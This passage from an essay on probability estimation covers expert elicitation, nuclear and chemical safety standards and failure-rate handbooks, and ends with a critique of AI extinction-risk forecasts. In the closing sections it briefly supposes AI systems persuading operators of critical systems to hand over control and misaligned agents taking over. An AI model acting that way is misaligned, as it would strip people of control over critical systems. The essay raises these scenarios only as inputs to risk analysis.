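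Cooke's method uses the seed questions to set the experts' weights, so comparing it with equal weighting on those same questions is not a fair test. The decision analyst Robert Clemen made this criticism in 2008. When he recalculated the weights with one question left out at a time and tested them on that question, he found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for the test on that question.

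In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies, using 80 per cent of the questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. Weighting experts by score did better than weighting them equally in 26 of the studies, on a measure that combines calibration and information. Score weighting was about twice as informative, but equal weighting was better calibrated on the test questions, so a regulator who mainly fears ranges that are too narrow might still prefer equal weighting.

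Experts' scores may also differ because of luck. An expert whose ranges are perfectly accurate still has about a one in ten chance of scoring 0.10 or less, so B might be as good as A. In 2021 Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts by randomly reshuffling the answers within panels. The real panels differed from the reshuffled ones far more than would be expected by chance, so at least part of the difference in skill is real.

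None of these tests can show that skill on the seed questions carries over to the questions that matter. In a reactor study, the uncertain quantity might be the pressure in a containment building after the core melts through its vessel, while the seeds might come from small laboratory experiments. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that someone has to judge whether the seeds are relevant. They cite evidence that performance on almanac questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field, and say that analysts who can't find suitable seeds should settle for another aim, such as a census.

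### What acceptance meant

In the 1990s the NRC had to decide how to treat probabilities elicited from experts for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The Department of Energy needed to predict how the site would behave for thousands of years, which nobody could measure. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) set out the NRC staff's position.

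They wrote that staff would continue to accept, "for review", analyses that used expert judgment. The department could submit such an analysis and the staff would examine it, but they did not promise to agree with the number. A good procedure made it easier to examine how the experts had reached the number, but didn't make it a measurement.

Kotra and colleagues said that people should distinguish judgment from measured data and from calculations based on accepted scientific laws. They wanted applicants to use it only after finding that other ways of getting the information were impractical. The staff had already criticised the department for relying on elicitation as a substitute for data, and worried that it could become an excuse for not collecting more.

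The three sources are harder to separate in practice, because measurements often need judgment before anyone can use them. Winkler and colleagues give the example of the solubility of radioactive elements. A chemist can measure it in a simple laboratory solution, but a repository contains many small environments with different chemistry, so someone has to judge how far the measurement applies there. One of the experts on a similar question about a repository in salt was an ocean chemist who knew a great deal about solubility but had no experience of the brines expected in the mine. The organisers had to supply information about the brines before the chemist could give a useful answer.

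### Guidance since 2011

The NRC's earlier guidance covered particular subjects, mainly waste and earthquakes. In 2011 the commissioners asked staff for guidance that would make the use of expert judgment more consistent across the agency. The NRC released a draft as a white paper in 2016 and issued *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* on 21 November 2024.

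The staff tried out the draft in three pilot elicitations, which all produced input values for risk analysis. The agency's recent study of accidents and their effects on the public also uses elicitation, for human errors and for leaks from the reactor's cooling system into connected low-pressure pipes.

The new guidance has ten steps, from defining the problem to peer review, which runs alongside the work. It adopts SSHAC's aim of representing the technical community and applies it beyond earthquakes. It doesn't settle the argument about how to weight experts' inputs, and lists guidance on this as future work.

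The NRC says that elicitation is no substitute for collecting data, but can be used when collecting more data or building a better model would be impractical. It also says that reviewers should ask the company for any information missing from the company's safety case, rather than fill the gaps with their own judgment. The guidance does not specify how much weight an elicited probability should have relative to other evidence, which the NRC treats as a separate question about decisions under uncertainty.

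## The three approaches in safety standards and in practice

The safety standard IEC/ISO 31010:2009 is written for any industry, unlike the NRC's guidance on elicitation, which covers the work of one agency. Clause 5.3.4 lists three general approaches to estimating a probability: historical data, predictive techniques such as fault trees, and asking experts. This list is the closest engineering counterpart to the typology of frequency, model and judgment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) prepared the standard together, and Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011) is an identical national edition.

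Under the clause, analysts may use the approaches "individually or jointly". Engineers mostly used them jointly, and some of the failure rates they looked up as data came from expert opinion.

### What clause 5.3.4 asks for

In the first approach, analysts identify relevant past events and extrapolate the probability that they will occur again. The data should suit the type of system and the operating standards of the organisation that runs it. Analysts shouldn't apply a careful operator's failure rate to a careless one, even if both own identical pumps. The drafters warn that estimates for events with a very low historical frequency will be very uncertain. If the data contain no occurrences, analysts can't assume that the event won't happen.

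As with Kaplan's 100 healthy mice, a clean record can be evidence against a high rate without distinguishing between low ones. If a plant has run for 30 years without an explosion, a rate of one explosion every 10 years is hard to believe, but the record does little to show whether the rate is one every 50 years or one every 5,000.

The second approach is for cases where historical data are missing or inadequate. Analysts work out how the system can fail, using techniques such as fault trees and event trees, and then combine numerical data on equipment, people and organisations. These data come from operating experience or published sources, so the second approach normally needs the first. The standard also tells analysts to allow for several parts failing from the same cause, as when a flood from one pump disables another. It suggests simulation for structures and equipment that weaken with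 age.

The third approach is expert opinion, gathered in a "systematic and structured process". Experts should use all relevant information, including historical records, experiments, the design, and facts about the particular system and organisation. An engineer who follows this rule will have read the failure log and studied the drawings before estimating a probability. If the estimate agrees with the log and the fault tree, that is only weak confirmation, because all three share much of their evidence.

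The clause lists four methods for obtaining judgments, including two very different ones, the Delphi method and paired comparisons. In the Delphi method, experts give answers, receive feedback on the group's answers and can revise their own. Goossens and Cooke object in *Expert judgement* that the early versions collected single best guesses, with no indication of how far off they might be. In paired comparisons, experts take two failures at a time and decide which is more probable. Ranking 20 failures this way takes 190 comparisons. Analysts need measured values for some of the failures to turn the ranking into probabilities, so the third approach may also depend on records.

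Clause 5.3.4 does not specify whether the final number is a rate or a degree of belief. Under the standard, however, analysts should document their data, assumptions and sources, and should not present results as more precise than the data and methods allow.

### Older and newer versions of the list

The list is older than the 2009 standard. Gosstandart's *Менеджмент риска* ("Risk management", 2002), a Russian standard, contains the same three approaches. Its drafters harmonised it with IEC's *Dependability management* (1995), so the 1995 standard very probably had the list too. Standards Australia's *Risk analysis of technological systems* (1998) reproduced the 1995 text for Australia and New Zealand. The IEC withdrew the 1995 standard in November 2009, when the new standard partly replaced it.

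The 1995 standard also starts from nearly the same three questions as Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper, as does CSA's *Risk Analysis Requirements and Guidelines*, a Canadian standard of 1991. The resemblance doesn't establish that either committee took the questions from that paper. The three questions also don't imply three approaches, since all the approaches are ways of answering the second question, about likelihood.

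The Russian text ranks the approaches more clearly than the 2009 standard does. In the Russian text, records and predictive techniques are each strong where the other is weak, and analysts should use both wherever possible so that one can check the other. They should turn to experts when those two are unavailable or insufficient. The 2009 standard keeps the idea that predictive techniques help where records are lacking, but its clause 5.3.4 no longer treats experts as the last resort. The clause also includes the warning about zero occurrences, which the Russian text lacks.

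The change in ranking makes sense if experts must consult the records and the design anyway, because their judgment then combines evidence rather than just substituting for it. But the older rule had the practical advantage of giving analysts a reason to look for data before they convened a panel.

In 2019 the IEC revised the standard again. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), which is identical to the revision, groups techniques by purpose. It lists the Delphi method, interviews and surveys under eliciting views from stakeholders and experts, and fault trees, event trees and Bayesian analysis under understanding consequences and likelihood. This arrangement fits how engineers use experts, who can supply a number for a fault tree or point out a missing branch.

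### Expert opinion in the data handbooks

Building a fault tree for a nuclear plant in the late 1970s required failure rates for many kinds of parts. One source for electrical parts was Standard 500 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In the first edition (IEEE, 1977), an appendix headed "Reliability data" takes up 510 of the 543 pages.

Saul Levine, the NRC's director of research, sent the handbook to the official in charge of reactor regulation with a *Research Information Letter* (1977). He described the handbook as a manual of failure rates for more than 1,000 electrical, electronic and sensing components, with uncertainty bounds for each rate. The NRC had supported it as an interim database for use until operating plants had reported enough failures. Levine didn't mention that most of the contents were expert opinion, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)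 describes them. The IAEA compiled about 1,000 records from 21 sources in the late 1980s and explained in a manual where they came from.

The second edition of Standard 500, from 1984, relied more on statistics. More than 200 experts contributed estimates by the Delphi method, and they were told to estimate only when they could find no statistical data. On average, about 80 per cent of the data in the handbook came from statistics. However, this share includes cases in which people had counted the failures in power grids and factories but estimated the number of components by judgment. For example, if a factory records 12 relay failures in a year and an engineer guesses that it has 4,000 relays, the calculated failure rate is 0.003 per relay per year. If the factory actually has 8,000 relays, the true rate is 0.0015.

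Other sources in the database mix the approaches in less obvious ways. For one NRC guide, specialists met in Washington for two days in April 1982 and agreed on a failure rate and an error factor for each type of component. The compilers compared these with an existing set and took the higher rate and the larger error factor. They multiplied and divided the rate by the error factor to get upper and lower bounds, treated all values between the bounds as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the mean:

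mean = (upper − lower) / ln(upper / lower).

Suppose the specialists gave a rate of 0.001 with an error factor of 10, and the existing set had 0.003 with an error factor of 3. The compilers would use 0.003 and 10, which give bounds of 0.0003 and 0.03 and a mean of 0.0064. That mean is more than twice the higher of the two original rates, and neither source contained it. The compilers were being deliberately cautious, but a reader who saw only 0.0064 in a table could easily have taken it for an average of observed failures.

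In the existing set, the probability that a standby pump or valve would fail when needed came from a hidden model. The compilers had multiplied an hourly failure rate by half a month instead of dividing failures by demands. They assumed monthly tests, and a fault that appears at a random time between tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. At 1 failure in 100,000 hours, this gives a probability of 0.0036. With tests every six months, the same calculation gives 0.022. The IAEA nevertheless considered the listed probabilities adequate for test intervals of up to five or six months, which seems generous.

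Even good records contain some estimation. The Swedish handbook in the database draws on 3,575 failure reports, and the IAEA rated it highly. But its compilers usually estimated the number of demands from test schedules and known plant disturbances, because nobody had counted them.

### Canvey Island

The same difficulty arose with chemical plants. Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had oil and gas installations close to people's homes. According to Hansard (1978), ministers asked in 1976 for an investigation of the dangers from existing and proposed installations, after an inquiry into whether to revoke a planning permission. GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* calls the resulting study, published in June 1978, the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom.

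Goossens and Cooke describe the Canvey study as the first extensive risk assessment of chemical installations and report that most of its data came from expert judgment. Someone classifying its estimates could therefore call them model-based, because the analysts calculated them, or judgment-based, because most of the data came from experts. Both labels would be accurate, but either alone would leave out something a Canvey resident might want to know.

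### When handbooks agree

Failure rates estimated by expert judgment can still be accurate. The IAEA noted that expert opinion had several times agreed very well with operating experience. This agreement supports the experts' reliability, provided they hadn't already seen the operating records.

Agreement between handbooks is weaker evidence. The IAEA thought it highly probable that some participants in the 1982 workshop had contributed to other databases, such as Standard 500, and had been influenced by earlier publications. It judged that every source not based entirely on operating experience depended to some degree on the Reactor Safety Study. Similar failure rates for a valve in three handbooks may therefore all come from the same group's opinion.

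Analysts also changed the ranges around borrowed figures. Reviewers had found some of the Reactor Safety Study's ranges too narrow, so analysts of the Zion nuclear plant, near Chicago, treated its 90 per cent ranges as 60 per cent ranges. For a range from a third of the median to three times the median, this nearly doubles the mean failure rate, because the wider distribution has a longer tail of high values. The increase came from the analysts' lower confidence in the old figures, not from more frequent failures.

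Analysts ranked their sources for the Shoreham plant in New York, which had no operating history. They first used rates from failures that other plants had reported to the regulator, then the reactor manufacturer's data, then the Reactor Safety Study, and finally the 1977 edition of Standard 500. Their order resembles the Russian standard's preference for records over experts.

Records have since replaced judgment for many common components. Gentillon's *Component Failure Data Handbook* (1991) calculated general failure rates mainly from plant-specific data in published risk assessments. The compilation by Ma and colleagues reports the counts themselves. Insurers' credibility formulas similarly give a guessed class rate less weight as claims come in.

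### Labels for the grounds of a figure

The IAEA database combines numbers from different kinds of sources, so each record gives both the publication the number came from and its "ultimate source", such as expert opinion or operating experience. Where a plant had updated a general failure rate with its own experience, the comments usually list the starting rate and the plant's failures separately, so a user who distrusts the starting rate can replace it and repeat the calculation.

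Other researchers proposed labels for results as well as inputs. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996), the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels at which an analysis can treat uncertainty. The examples in the table are for the invented cooling pump.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard | The pump might not start |
| 1 | The worst case | It doesn't start and the vessel explodes |
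| 2 | A plausible upper bound | It fails in at most 2 starts in 100 |
| 3 | A best estimate | It fails in 3 starts in 1,000 |
| 4 | One risk curve | The yearly probability of each size of loss |
| 5 | Several risk curves | A curve for each level of confidence |

Level 5 is Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves. Paté-Cornell didn't think every decision needed it. If a cheap guard rail removes a hazard, knowing that the hazard exists may be enough. Her levels describe how fully an analysis expresses uncertainty, not where its numbers came from. Analysts can produce a level 5 result entirely from judgment, and they may use a plant's excellent failure log to produce only a single level 3 figure because that is all the manager asked for.

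Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz paid more attention to sources in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). Their scheme, NUSAP, describes a quantity by its numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from laboratory reports. Assessment is an overall judgment of reliability, and pedigree is a set of scores for how people produced the number. The score for data is 4 for experimental data, 3 for historical or field data, 2 for calculated data, 1 for educated guesses and 0 for uneducated guesses. Other scores cover the theory behind the number and how far colleagues accept it.

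This scale ranks records above calculations and calculations above judgment, much as the typology tends to. It lets readers see at once whether a breaker failure rate was counted or guessed. But a fixed order can mislead, because field data from before a pump's refit would still score 3, while an estimate from an engineer with a long record of accurate forecasts would score 1. The relay rate, with its counted numerator and guessed denominator, doesn't fit any single score. Funtowicz and Ravetz's separate scores reduce this problem, though people still need judgment to assign them.

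The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. In its 2010 guidance to authors, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the evidence and how far it agrees. Authors may base a likelihood on any of the three approaches (statistics, models or expert views), and the same likelihood scale applies to all of them.

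The two scales come close to what Peirce asked for, one number for the probability and another for the knowledge behind it. Keeping them separate proved difficult. For its 2007 report, the IPCC defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made confidence another probability. The 2010 guidance removed those numbers, so authors can now give a finding low confidence because the evidence is limited, without implying that the finding is probably false.

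### Whether the sorting depends on the model

In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), the structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen questioned a different distinction, between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. They argued that an uncertainty is one or the other only within a particular model. Analysts call it epistemic if they see a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if they don't. For example, uncertainty about the strength of the concrete in a standing building is epistemic, because someone can drill out a sample and test it. For a building that hasn't been built yet, the analyst may treat the same variation in strength as aleatory.

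The choice still matters, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also pointed out, because an unknown fact that several parts share makes their failures dependent. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps like the one in the earlier example, each with a 0.1 chance of a bad relay and an overall failure probability of 0.0029. If the relays vary independently from pump to pump, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.0029², or about 0.0000084. If both relays came from one shipment and are either both bad or both sound, the probability is nearly five times as high, about 0.000041, which is also the probability that one such pump fails on both of its first two starts.

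The probability for each pump is the same in both models. An analyst who treats relay quality as varying randomly between pumps, when the uncertainty is about whether one shipment was bad, will overestimate the safety the second pump adds.

The three approaches depend less on the model in this respect. Redrawing the fault tree doesn't change whether someone counted breaker failures or guessed the rate, so source labels work well for single inputs.

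The labels work much less well for whole estimates. Suppose an analyst has a counted failure rate of 0.00086 for the pump's breaker and asks the plant's engineers how often operators leave the control switch off. They suggest 0.005. If these two causes are independent and we ignore all others, the probability that the pump fails to start is about 0.0059. This result is correctly labelled "model-based", but the labels on the inputs are more useful because they show that about 85 per cent of the probability comes from the engineers' suggestion. The plant should therefore check the switch before collecting more data on breakers.

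Catastrophe models and asteroid estimates also combine these approaches, on a larger scale. The estimates that come closest to using a single approach are simple ratios of counts, such as breaker failures per demand, but even there someone had to decide which breakers and demands to count.

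## Inductive, deductive and subjective estimates of AI extinction risk

Researchers who estimate the probability of human extinction have no earlier cases to draw on, unlike a plant manager who has no failure log but can look up the records of other pumps. They had been comparing ways around this problem for more than a decade when Narayanan and Kapoor argued, in July 2024, that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI.

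### Earlier lists of methods

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, argued that no existing estimate of extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared several methods, from asking people for a number to building Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect one another's probabilities. They recommended combining the methods.

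Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They described ten methods, including extrapolation from records, fault trees, individual opinions, surveys and structured elicitation. They rated each method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and every method did badly on at least one of these. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

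Beard and colleagues wanted people to keep estimating AI risk, but with fewer loose surveys and more structured elicitation, such as the Delphi method. One problem they mention is that survey medians don't combine properly. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02 that someone will build superintelligence, and 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 that it would then cause extinction. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.1, but the experts' own overall probabilities are 0.009, 0.1 and 0.01, which have a median of 0.01.

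Estimates based on models could also disagree. Two sets of researchers multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure to estimate the chance that flu research would start a pandemic. The two estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Beard and colleagues.

Seth Baum replied in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the probability of existential catastrophe can't be estimated from past events, because the worst catastrophes have never happened. He split each probability into the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and the chance that the event would be severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. He found that easier methods tend to give worse results, and argued that many decisions don't need a probability.

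### Three ways to convince a sceptic

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly must therefore justify this to those who would lose by it. If its reason is a forecast, the forecaster must supply the justification. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such forecasts with odds on the Kentucky Derby, which anyone can ignore, and they do not object to companies using extinction forecasts privately.

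They say that a forecaster has basically three ways to convince a sceptic: past observations (an inductive estimate), a reliable model (a deductive one) or personal judgment (a subjective one). They argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of induction is car insurance. An insurer's risk estimate might change by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers it uses, but that is accurate enough for its purposes. Political events are harder to classify. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction risk, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these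 whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

This is a good reason not to adopt any of those frequencies as the probability. A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, proposed another class: encounters between societies with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. As the reader acknowledged, if we accepted that class, we would still need the probability that AI becomes both much more capable than people and separate from them.

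Narayanan and Kapoor say that the main unknowns in a deductive estimate are technological progress and governance, and that nobody has a reliable mathematical model of either. Some researchers have estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a brain. Even if that assumption is correct, the estimate does not show whether people would lose control of the system.

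They describe the remaining type, subjective estimates, as guesses. In their view, a judgment still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining that basis. They allow that people can't always explain their intuitions, so an unexplained number may have a good source, but a sceptic has no way to tell whether it does.

Even if none of the three methods can establish an exact probability, the evidence may still rule some probabilities out. As with the overdue *Waratah*, a sceptic might reject an exact figure for AI extinction risk, such as 3 per cent, and still accept that one in a billion is too low.

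### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about subjective estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 89 experts took part in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and explain their reasons.

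The median AI expert put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The same range for the superforecasters ran from a figure too close to zero to read off the published graph up to 1 per cent. The two medians differed by a factor of about eight, while the upper and lower quartiles of the AI experts alone differed by a factor of 48.

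The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the organisers reported that few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' reasons. Some forecasters thought an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no special knowledge or quantitative models behind these ideas, especially those about what would happen once powerful AI existed.

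The reasons are stronger evidence against the forecasts than the spread is. The two estimates of pandemic risk from flu research differed far more than the tournament's quartiles, although both came from a model. A narrower spread would not have been much evidence that the forecasts were sound, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect later forecasters to start from the published medians, which could bring the numbers together without any new evidence. The main reason for rejecting the forecasts therefore has to be that the participants had so little to base any number on, rather than that they disagreed.

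### Whether a track record is a fourth ground

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still have a track record of being right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these have been invaluable in forecasting political events, but they give three reasons why track records fail for extinction risk.

There are three problems with using forecasters' track records to judge their estimates of AI extinction risk. First, skill at one task may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it. Second, nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon. Third, there is a mathematical argument that forecasting scores barely penalise people for overestimating small risks.

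They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. How many forecasts would it take to see that F is better?

The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage per question is approximately

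logarithmic score: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 = 0.00000033.

F's advantage is tiny with either score because G's forecasts are wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). N has to be about 160 million with the logarithmic score, and 900 billion with the Brier score, before this standard deviation is as small as F's advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor give these numbers as orders of magnitude, 10⁸ and 10¹², and conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating small risks.

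That conclusion is too strong, because the huge numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, they score identically on every question with a true probability of at least 1 per cent, so luck on those questions cancels out. About 100,000 shared questions then give F a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than G under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would have true probabilities below 1 per cent, and an evaluator who could identify them in advance would need no others.

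Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 per cent to each of 500 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of none happening would be less than 1 in 100.

Scores can therefore show that someone habitually overestimates small risks, if that person has answered enough questions about rare events, but not that they overestimate this particular risk. The problem of relevance remains, and it is the most important of the three. Beard and colleagues reached a similar view of Cooke's method of weighting experts by their scores. They thought success at predicting near-term AI developments might be some evidence of how good a person's long-term forecasts are, but saw no obvious way to establish how much. They also report that superforecasters did noticeably worse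 on questions more than a year ahead.

A track record is in one respect a fourth way to convince a sceptic, because it lets people rely on a number without knowing where it came from. The reasoning is still inductive, but its reference class is the forecaster's earlier forecasts instead of earlier catastrophes, much like Reichenbach's series of chronicles. A track record therefore doesn't need a separate entry in a list of sources, though it probably does in a list of ways to persuade people. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as the possible support for subjective estimates, which means a judgment can be persuasive without a stated inductive or deductive basis.

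Narayanan and Kapoor do endorse forecasts of AI milestones, because the questions resolve soon enough for people to build relevant track records. But they worry about what the questions measure. More than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought gave policymakers very little information.

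### Reasons to suspect inflated estimates

If no one can test the forecasts, policymakers may want to know whether they are likely to be too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor think they are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and those who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but neither shows how much to lower an estimate.

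They also blame the logarithmic score. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they argue that someone with a range of estimates should report the higher end. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, which may be well above the median.

The cooling pump manager's median estimate of the failure rate was 0.001, but the small chance of a bad relay raised the mean to 0.0029, which is the probability that the pump will fail at its next start. Anyone who sold insurance at the median would expect to lose money. For the same reason, a forecaster who thinks AI is almost certainly harmless but might be very dangerous should report the mean.

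### Comparison with the older schemes

The essay's three terms look like new names for the sources in IEC/ISO 31010. The table compares the essay's categories with those of Knight, Kaplan and Garrick, and the standard.

| | Knight | Kaplan and Garrick | IEC/ISO 31010 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Statistical probability: a rate tabulated from similar cases | Frequency: the result of repeated trials, real or imagined | Historical data, extrapolated to the future | Inductive: an estimate from a reference class |
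| Model | A priori probability: a count of equally probable cases | No separate kind; knowledge of the design helps to shape the distribution | Predictive techniques, such as fault trees | Deductive: an estimate that follows from a reliable model |
| Judgment | Estimate: a judgment about a case with no valid class | No separate kind; "probability" is confidence based on all the evidence | Expert opinion, which should draw on records and the design | Subjective: a guess without either of the other grounds |
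| If records are missing | People estimate anyway, and profits depend on how well they do it | Analysts use a wider distribution | Analysts turn to models or experts and report the uncertainty | Governments should not rely on the number unless a good model supports it |

The typology has changed most in its purpose. The engineers' standard lists ways to obtain a probability, and Knight classified probabilities to explain profit. Narayanan and Kapoor list ways to persuade someone who doubts a probability, so their version connects how a probability was obtained to what justifies others in relying on it.

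The judgment category changes the most as a result. In the standard, expert judgment combines the other sources, but in the essay it covers any estimate made without records or models. An estimate based on a hundred weak clues about AI and a number picked at random would both fall into this category.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that people with little data had no choice but to use probability, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat a lack of data as a reason not to use the number at all. The two positions are compatible if the first applies to an engineer using the number privately and the second to a government using it to restrict other people. They conflict when regulators act on probabilities elicited from experts, as they do with earthquakes near nuclear plants. But those experts had records of smaller earthquakes, and AI forecasters have nothing comparable.

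Narayanan and Kapoor say that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that no event has a single correct reference class. This is close to Knight's view that no sharp line separates statistical probabilities from estimates. Unlike Richard von Mises, they accept probabilities for unique events in principle. They also want every forecast to come with the process and evidence behind it, as the Lewis group demanded of the Reactor Safety Study in 1978.

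None of this shows where Narayanan and Kapoor got their categories. Their essay doesn't cite Knight, the standard, or Kaplan and Garrick, and no source documents that its typology descends from them. People who study extinction and reactor risks have certainly been in contact. For example, *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) appeared in conference proceedings edited by John Garrick, Kaplan's co-author, but that is evidence about a different paper. "Inductive" and "deductive" are also ordinary philosophical words, which Narayanan and Kapoor could have adopted without reading any risk analysis.

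### Estimates from several sources

A person can combine a model with judgments about almost anything, as the analysts at Canvey Island did. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, discuss combining methods mainly for asteroids, and say the approach works only because an impact is purely physical.

A reader who commented on AI Snake Oil did this for an AI takeover. The reader gave a probability to each of five steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

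- people develop artificial general intelligence: 0.95;
- they build powerful agents before it becomes easy to align them with human goals: 0.65;
- alignment fails for very powerful agents: 0.2;
- the misaligned systems are able to take over: 0.5;
- no well-aligned AI stops them: 0.15.

Multiplying these gives 0.0093, or about 1 per cent. The arithmetic is deductive, but all five inputs are judgments. The reader then lowered the estimate to about 1 in 10,000 because of a general distrust of doomsday predictions and detailed long-range forecasts. This adjustment divided the estimate by nearly a hundred, so it affected the result more than any of the five steps.

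Another reader objected to the structure, because there are many AI companies and many ways for things to go wrong. If ten developers each ran an independent risk of 0.93 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9 per cent. The risks would not be independent, since developers use similar methods and learn from one another's mistakes, but the objection gives readers something specific to argue about, which the label "subjective" would have hidden. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) likewise derives rough estimates of the probability of doom from a classification of ways humanity might survive.

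Breaking up the estimate makes it easier to see which evidence would help, such as tests of how often alignment methods fail, but it does not replace that evidence. A sceptic who rejects the 0.2 for failed alignment has no more reason than before to accept the 1 per cent.

### Replies to the essay

An employee of Metaculus replied that numbers are useful because words are vague. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction through AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had thought such an attack only 1 per cent likely and raises the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had thought it 80 per cent likely and raises the estimate only to 10.2 per cent. The size of each change shows how surprised the person was.

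The example supports the employee's case, probably unintentionally, because the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original figure. If the person had used words such as "negligible", nobody would have noticed. But finding the inconsistency doesn't show which number to change, and consistent numbers can still be badly wrong.

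The same reply reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a probability of 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted this kind of forecast. Russia had invaded its neighbours before, and the question had an answer within weeks.

Several readers asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, as they wrote, if nobody can estimate it. They had partly answered this in a footnote, arguing that because high estimates are being used to justify limits on freedom, the people who want the limits have to show that the estimates are not inflated. This argument assigns the burden of proof, but it gives no reason to believe that the risk is low or that restrictions would increase it.

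*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, defends that claim on the grounds that restrictions would concentrate powerful AI in a few hands and create single points of failure. It says only that such policies "might" make catastrophic risks worse, which is easier to defend than the earlier version. This argument is causal and gives no probability. Supporters of restrictions can offer causal arguments too, so the dispute then depends on whose argument is better, and the distinction between inductive, deductive and subjective estimates no longer favours either side.

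Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether the risk is high or low, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they admit in the 2025 paper that some choices don't have an option that works in both cases. Making powerful AI widely available would prevent a few companies or states from controlling it, but might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. A government has to weigh these dangers against each other, even if it never states a probability.

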